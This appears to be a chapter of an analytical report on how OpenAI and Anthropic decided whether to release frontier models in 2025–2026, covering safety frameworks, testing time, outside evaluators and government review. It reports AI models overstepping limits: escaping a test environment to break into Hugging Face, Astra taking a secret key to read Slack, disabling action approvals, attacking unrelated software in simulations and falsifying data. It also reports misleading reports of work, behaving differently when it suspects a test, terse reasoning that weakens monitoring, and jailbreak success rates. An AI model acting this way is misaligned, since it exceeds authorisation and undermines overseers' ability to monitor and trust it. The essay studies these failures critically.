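Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This leaves out conditions that make the clause considerably narrower. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competition, rather than safety, governs the company's decisions.

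The argument for the clause, and for Google DeepMind's similar allowance, is that the marginal risk may be small, while strict safeguards still keep biologists from getting useful answers. Requiring public acknowledgement is also valuable because it prevents OpenAI from using the clause in secret.

The other conditions are weaker. OpenAI judges whether the overall risk would rise, and the more dangerous the rival's release, the easier it is to conclude that one more model adds little risk. The minimum set by "more protective" also depends on the rival. If one company releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more protective. Each later release by an even less careful developer could lower the minimum again.

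OpenAI may also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their known safeguards. This seems to be the larger loophole, because only a formal reduction requires a public statement, and OpenAI doesn't explain where ordinary judgement ends and a formal reduction begins.

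Leadership can also change the framework, after the advisory group reviews the proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, as it would for a launch. Material changes to OpenAI's separate legal framework go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI promises to publish these changes and its reasons within 30 days of updating the document, so the public could learn of a weaker rule after OpenAI has launched a model under it.

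### Less time to test

In April 2025, days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for safety, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

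OpenAI similarly explains in the framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. It also needs occasional deeper studies to check that the tests still work.

This answer is fairly convincing for automated tests. A developer can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, and waiting another month wouldn't make the score more accurate. It's much less convincing for work that depends on people. Novices in a laboratory study need weeks to grow their cultures, and a specialist looking for a jailbreak may need several days to understand how the safeguards work before making any progress.

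Time matters especially for rule-out evaluations, since rushed testers may not draw out the model's full ability. Suppose a team needs 15 days to build the tools that let a model break into a well-defended network, but the developer gives it five. The model fails and scores below the threshold, so the advisory group receives a favourable report, even though nobody ignored or changed the criterion. To prevent this, a developer has to set a minimum testing time along with the threshold, as the EU's Code does with its 20 business days for most tests.

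A developer can save more time by deciding that a model doesn't need the full process. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the week of the update, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

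### The Preparedness team

The advisory group also depends on the people who supply its evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that no one appeared to have lost their job and that the company called the change streamlining.

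OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its account.

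TNW notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute that the work was divided among senior staff. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. TNW worried mainly that nobody would see the whole picture, and OpenAI's answer partly addresses this, because Jain can see it. But a head of safety with many other duties can't fully replace a group that works on catastrophic risk every day.

There are good arguments for splitting up such a team, since specialists who work beside the engineers learn about problems sooner and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But an evaluator who shares a manager and a deadline with the people building the model may find it harder to write an unwelcome report. OpenAI's reporting line to the head of safety should reduce that pressure, though TNW reports that in July the company had also moved safety back into its research organisation.

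The turnover among senior staff is harder to defend. Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness for only about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. None of this proves that OpenAI's assessments got worse, and the company slowed work on its next model in August. But the new people have less experience of the earlier launches and may find it harder to tell Altman that a model isn't ready.

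### The US government's review

US officials also held up launches in 2026, although the formal review was voluntary. President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners, so officials can see a model well before the public does. Nair (2026) reported for Reuters that officials were concerned that military or intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the technology.

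In June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the government. After further government testing, the Department of Commerce approved a broad launch, according to a single unnamed source quoted by the news site Axios. In early July, OpenAI announced that the public would get the most capable version, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Neither the White House nor the department immediately responded to Reuters.

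TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review framework "expressly disclaims preclearance", meaning that a developer doesn't need the government's permission to launch. The word "approved" is therefore not quite accurate, and OpenAI could have refused to wait. When it later submitted GPT-6 Astra, officials asked for no changes, according to Brockman, the company's president.

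Anthropic's experience shows why a company might not want to refuse a voluntary request. The government ordered it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over national security risks, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Nair places the end of the suspension in the week before OpenAI's announcement, so the suspension probably began in June, the month of the GPT-5.6 delay. OpenAI was dealing with a voluntary request at about the time its main rival was under a compulsory order.

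The legal basis for that order is less clear. Nair doesn't identify a law, but TechCentral, which carried the report, refers to "export curbs" in a related headline. US export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, which would fit the concern about China and Russia. They would fit less well if the suspension also cut off American customers, which Nair doesn't specify.

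Nair also doesn't describe a test that the models had failed, or one that they passed before the government relented. Anthropic had warned that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If the government required complete resistance, no developer could meet the standard. If it required less, other developers would need to know the criterion to prepare for it. The government may have good reasons to keep some of its evidence secret, particularly about foreign intelligence services. It could still publish the kind of ability that concerns it, the deadline for its decision and the conditions for lifting an order.

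Unlike a company's own reviewers, government officials don't earn anything from the launch, and they may know about threats that the developer doesn't. But they have other interests, including helping American companies stay ahead of foreign ones, and a company whose launch they block has little chance to challenge an unpublished test.

### Testers and auditors from outside

Much of the US government's technical expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff evaluate frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, by agreement with developers. These institutes can warn a company about a problem it has missed, but a poor result doesn't automatically stop the launch. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according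 to TNW.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and in November it reached agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but that it will also publish them.

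The evaluators have much less freedom than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a test result is unlikely to want the company informed first.

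OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, which should help keep the evaluators independent. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to messages that may contain customers' data or plans for unreleased products.

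The assessments focus on training and internal use, so they aren't a final check on each public launch. Apollo could spend four months on its work while OpenAI releases several models. Its findings could still affect later decisions, especially if they give Kolter's committee evidence that doesn't come from management.

ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed this voluntary agreement with Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. thezvi thinks OpenAI's programme may well satisfy the accord, but notes that the company's announcement omits Altman's stronger pledge.

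An audit of controls can confirm that OpenAI ran the required tests, that the advisory group received both reports and that the chief executive signed the decision, but a reckless launch could pass all of these checks. To answer the most important question, whether the decision was sound, the auditor also needs to examine the tests and the reasoning, which takes technical expertise and access to the model.

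OpenAI now supports making outside assessment compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for national requirements. Lehane also endorses two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and another to set independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. These would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly or incompetent auditor, but as Lehane describes them, neither would let an assessor delay a launch.

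## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, the next held back

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking exercises escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test and believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

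Astra, a stronger model still in development, was not involved in this. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the cyber level at which a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day. It had rated no previous model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High.

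### A month of pauses

OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, starting to monitor every use of the model as an agent, and slowing its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

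On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

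OpenAI's explanations of the pause differ a little. In its August post, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it described the pause as following the incident and as a way to harden its training systems. The break-in and the Astra results probably both contributed, since the break-in showed that a closed environment could leak and Astra made a leak more dangerous.

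The Critical threshold explains the restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI also paused other training, apparently because of the accident. The company concluded that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Part of its evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model receives a description of each flaw, along with its fix, and has five attempts to build a working attack. The model earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any attempt succeeds. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

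OpenAI suspected that this score was too high because the flaws were public and Astra might have read about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on these was 31.5 per cent. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, reached 5.5 per cent. Astra's scores of 100 and 31.5 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the newer figure counts only complete attacks and the newer flaws may be harder. Still, the perfect score alone would have exaggerated how reliably Astra could attack something unfamiliar.

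The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving hints. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build they had used lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official version. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

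Irregular, an outside security company, had more qualified findings. In its largest set of tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have argued against the rating on the grounds that one browser and one operating system aren't many, and that Irregular had seen no fully hardened target compromised. Instead, it accepted the rating and the stricter duties that came with it. This is good evidence that it applied the threshold honestly, though it also shows how much the outcome depended on how the company interpreted "many" and "hardened".

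### OpenAI's evidence for releasing it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could prove that a flaw was exploitable, the model completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access.

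OpenAI's case for release also relied on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. All the figures in this table are OpenAI's own, and the company ran the first four tests without the public product's full set of safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests that used a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
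| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Kept trying after a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks | 73 | 34 |

The jailbreak comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over Sol. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. As a useful control, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data for Astra. About one prompt in twelve still succeeded against Astra, and OpenAI relied on its classifiers to catch what the model let through. Four outside firms attacked the model and its safeguards together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the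 company says it has put mitigations in place.

The test with off-limits targets imitates the situation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, the test its models had been attempting in July, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that wasn't part of the task. A model could work honestly on a nearly impossible problem or cheat by attacking the service. Sol attacked the service in 55.4 per cent of runs, a figure OpenAI had announced two days earlier as 56 per cent. Astra never attacked it, and solved the real problem 1.3 per cent of the time. On a slightly updated version of the test later in September, Sol's attack rate was 59.6 per cent and Astra's was still zero.

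OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though its training penalises cheating in general. It also warns that the test used only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

For the simulation, OpenAI took past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both models generate a new one. Other software imitated the responses of files and tools. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Neither model reached grade 4.

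A difference as large as 34 against 73 would very rarely occur by chance. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the genuine record from a pair chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Minor flags also fell, from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

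In one of the remaining failures, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it set up a recurring helper with much broader permissions than the job needed and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Serious flags occurred in about one task in 1,600. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers', so the simulation is better evidence about internal use than about public use.

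In these results, Astra's failures disappeared in the tests that resemble the July incident but fell only by half, or to a third, in more ordinary work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this pattern that OpenAI had patched the behaviour it knew about and left the underlying problem in place.

The post overstates its case by describing minor flags as almost equally common in the two models, when Astra had about 30 per cent fewer. A more innocent explanation is that attacking a separate service is a conspicuous violation, so training could stop a model from doing it long before teaching it to recognise every minor breach of its permissions. OpenAI's tests can't show which explanation is right, because a patched model and a well-aligned one would both score zero on the planted targets.

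*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts on everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The counts have some value for customers, because everyday tasks are most of what matters to them, but they are weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a rare situation with much more at stake.

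Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version, far short of the EU Code's 20 business days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

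### Monitoring Astra in public use

OpenAI's second safeguard is a monitor that follows Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it with tools. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review what happened and decide whether to resume. The monitor runs alongside Astra, so Astra may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also varies between products.

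OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no figure. The company's estimate of about 20 per cent extra computing applies to internal work, where the amount varied widely between tasks. OpenAI also expects the system to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, which more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it had done better on the alignment tests, and because the company regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

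That reasoning is sound only if the alignment tests don't depend on the same evidence, and some of them do. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning. If Astra writes down less of what it intends, OpenAI would flag it less often even if it behaved no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since many serious violations are visible in the model's actions, and OpenAI found Astra's actions easier to interpret than Sol's. But the true improvement could well be smaller than 53 per cent.

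OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is. If it published a figure before testing the next model, it would have a pre-defined criterion where it now relies on judgement.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In a different test, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. It then counted how often the model attacked outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they depend on. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk.

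Before the launch, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This is encouraging for customers who spell out every limit, but most people don't think to list everything an agent must leave alone. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being prompted to.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. TNW reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the pre-release version completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates presumably come from different conditions than the 60 in 499 figure.

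Sol behaved far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test with planted targets, but Astra behaved worse in the institute's test. One reason may be that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. Another may be that Astra often considered, sometimes correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have behaved differently as a result. The institute accepts that its evidence would be much weaker if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated. It adds that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

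The institute's test counts against OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but it covers a narrow set of behaviours and doesn't show that Astra is less aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI had included the 60 in 499 result in its system card without disputing it. On 9 September it added a caution that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

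### Which criteria existed before the model

OpenAI had met part of the strict standard for a pre-defined criterion well before Astra. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined the Critical level for cybersecurity and required safeguards at that level during both development and release. Because of these rules, OpenAI restricted its own researchers and took 27 days from first announcement to launch.

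OpenAI had retired its older cyber tests because its models were scoring too close to the maximum, and it assembled the newer set of V8 flaws because it distrusted Astra's perfect score. Strictly speaking, adding a test after seeing a result breaks the rule, but OpenAI had a good reason and didn't use the lower score to avoid the Critical rating.

OpenAI had not published a numerical threshold for "sufficient" cyber safeguards before the model, and the system card doesn't provide one. The card reports that an internal document informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were "sufficient". OpenAI keeps the full document private partly because it could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of how a classifier works, but a weaker reason to withhold how often it is allowed to fail.

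Without a pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent, instead of 91.5 per cent, would have stopped the launch, or whether OpenAI would still have released the model if the institute had counted 120 attacks instead of 60. The published material also sets no limit on how many versions of the model OpenAI could test before choosing one to release.

OpenAI does set numerical thresholds in advance for some capability tests. In biology, it compared Astra's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge with thresholds based on expert performance. Astra passed three, so OpenAI kept it at the High level as a precaution. OpenAI also had thresholds for the Critical level on four tests, and Astra scored below all of them. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, but outsiders can at least see how far below them Astra scored.

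OpenAI also has some internal thresholds for behaviour. It says it strengthened its alignment "thresholds" during the August pause, and it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Raising a threshold after an accident is much less suspicious than lowering one, since it can't help a weak model pass. But OpenAI didn't publish the old or new values, so outsiders can't verify that the thresholds went up.

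Setting behaviour tests early is difficult. OpenAI built its tests of the automatic reviewer and of warnings after Astra had finished training, which made them better evidence because the model couldn't have trained on them. If OpenAI had published the tests a year earlier, the tasks might have ended up in the training data. A developer can avoid this by writing the tasks after training and setting the pass mark before running them. It could also have an outside assessor hold the pass mark until the results are in.

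### Why GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet the bar

When OpenAI made its next decision, it had not yet resumed training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company had also disclosed cases of agents accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

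On 28 September, the day the British institute published its finding, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user.

These faults are related but distinct. An agent exceeds its scope if it rewrites one program when asked to repair another. It exceeds its authorisation if it uses an administrator's password without permission. If it then reports only that the repair succeeded, the user can't discover either problem. Poor reporting therefore makes the other faults more serious and harder to count.

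Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up on a task when obstacles arise. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A customer wants an agent that tries another approach when the first one fails, but some of the alternatives will be forbidden.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. The old model gives up in 60 and keeps trying in 40, breaking a rule in 4 of those. The new model gives up in only 10 and keeps trying in 90. If it breaks rules at the same rate when it keeps trying, it will break them in 9 tasks. Users would then see more than twice as many violations, even though the new model is no more inclined to break a rule when it keeps trying, but they would also get much more work done.

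The same effect can make a model look safe when it is only making less effort. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that it had up to a year of simulated time, the model ignored warnings a little less often than when it had four minutes. OpenAI cautioned that the model might have been putting less effort into the tasks rather than respecting the warnings more. A good launch criterion would therefore set one limit for violations and another for tasks abandoned without good reason, so that a developer couldn't meet the first limit by making its model useless.

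OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such limit before the decision. Jain called the company's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high" but gave no number in the statements that CBS News and NPR quote. The Astra system card contains scores for scope, authorisation and honest reporting, but no pass marks.

Judging by what OpenAI released, its bar for release can't have required that a model never exceed its scope. GPT-6 Astra had kept trying after a warning or denial in 19 per cent of test runs. On 29 September, the day after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the company launched "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra. In a test where a dot had to keep track of changing permissions, it went moderately beyond its task in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

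The later GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to its system card, so a simple comparison with the previous model doesn't quite explain OpenAI's release decisions either. If OpenAI applied the same standard to all three models, it must have allowed some decline in honest reporting. It may instead have weighed that decline against improvements elsewhere, or changed the standard.

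OpenAI would help outsiders most by publishing the test scores of the model it held back. Developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model, so the public has pages of results for GPT-6 Astra and a few sentences about GPT-6.1 Astra. With both sets of scores, readers could see roughly where OpenAI set its threshold for release. They could also judge whether the test results alone explain the decision, or whether the September incidents and the White House meeting planned for the next day might have influenced it.

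OpenAI still made a sacrifice by holding back the model, which it could have avoided by describing GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement in persistence. A developer that relied only on its Critical threshold would have had no particular reason to stop, because the faults Jain described concern the model's behavior, not how dangerous its abilities are.

### A Critical model for vetted customers

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that the company rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and offered it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as attacking a client's systems to test their defences. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

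OpenAI says its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed repairs, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. These results show why defenders want the model and why OpenAI wouldn't want to offer it to everyone.

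GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, but OpenAI released them differently. It gave Astra to the public and blocked most of its offensive abilities, while it made Cyber's abilities available and limited who could use them. Either approach could reduce the risk enough, but they need different evidence. OpenAI mainly needs to know how often Astra's refusals and classifiers fail, and whether it can recognise a dishonest Cyber customer or notice when someone has stolen an honest customer's account. A Critical rating means that OpenAI needs strong safeguards, but a separate criterion for each kind of access would have to specify how strong they must be.

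## Staged release, monitoring after launch, and withdrawal

Offering a model only to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, keeps it away from most of the people who would misuse it. It also lets the developer see how the model behaves in real work before releasing it to everyone. Tests before launch can't replace observing real use, partly because they are much smaller in scale.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. By the earlier rule for rare failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 300,000 failures a day. Much lower rates would still cause failures every day, and the tests would almost certainly miss them:

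| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 tests | Average failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 1 |

A billion uses a day is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands. One failure a day hardly matters if the model misquotes a recipe, but matters a great deal if it supplies a missing step in making a weapon.

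Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast such failures. A model's answers vary, so a question it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in many thousands of tries. They estimate that probability for each question in a test set, then look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. Suppose the worst question in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million (10^6) tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 100,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

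They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. A developer could use such a forecast to spot trouble, but not to know whether to expect 10 dangerous answers or 100. The forecasts also extend to only about a thousand times the number of tests, so a developer with 10,000 tests could forecast the risk from 10 million uses, which is about 15 minutes of traffic at a billion uses a day. The method assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but attackers change their questions when they learn what works.

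A model can also become more dangerous after launch without any change to its weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously. Startups build products on them, and a political group is soon using them to destabilise a small country's government. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise warns that later integrations and uses can bring risks that a pre-launch assessment didn't identify. A developer should therefore treat a new tool or a much higher limit almost as a new launch, with its own tests.

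### What Anthropic learned from Claude Mythos Preview

A staged release lets a developer look for such problems while the model still has few users. Anthropic took this approach in early April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

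Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

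Anthropic concluded that checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress in software security. A benchmark could not have measured how overloaded open-source maintainers were, because that depends on how many there are and how much time they have. The count of 75 repairs makes progress look somewhat slower than it was, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

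Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company extended the project on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

In both the May and June announcements, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor that Glasswing's members received that day with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry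 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made these safeguards cautious, so they also diverted some legitimate requests. It expected to divert fewer as testing continued after launch.

A week is very little time to turn inadequate safeguards into adequate ones, so the work was presumably almost finished on 2 June. Anthropic had both its own staff and external testers attack Fable 5 before the launch. But neither announcement specified the test result required for public access, so outsiders can't tell what changed during that week.

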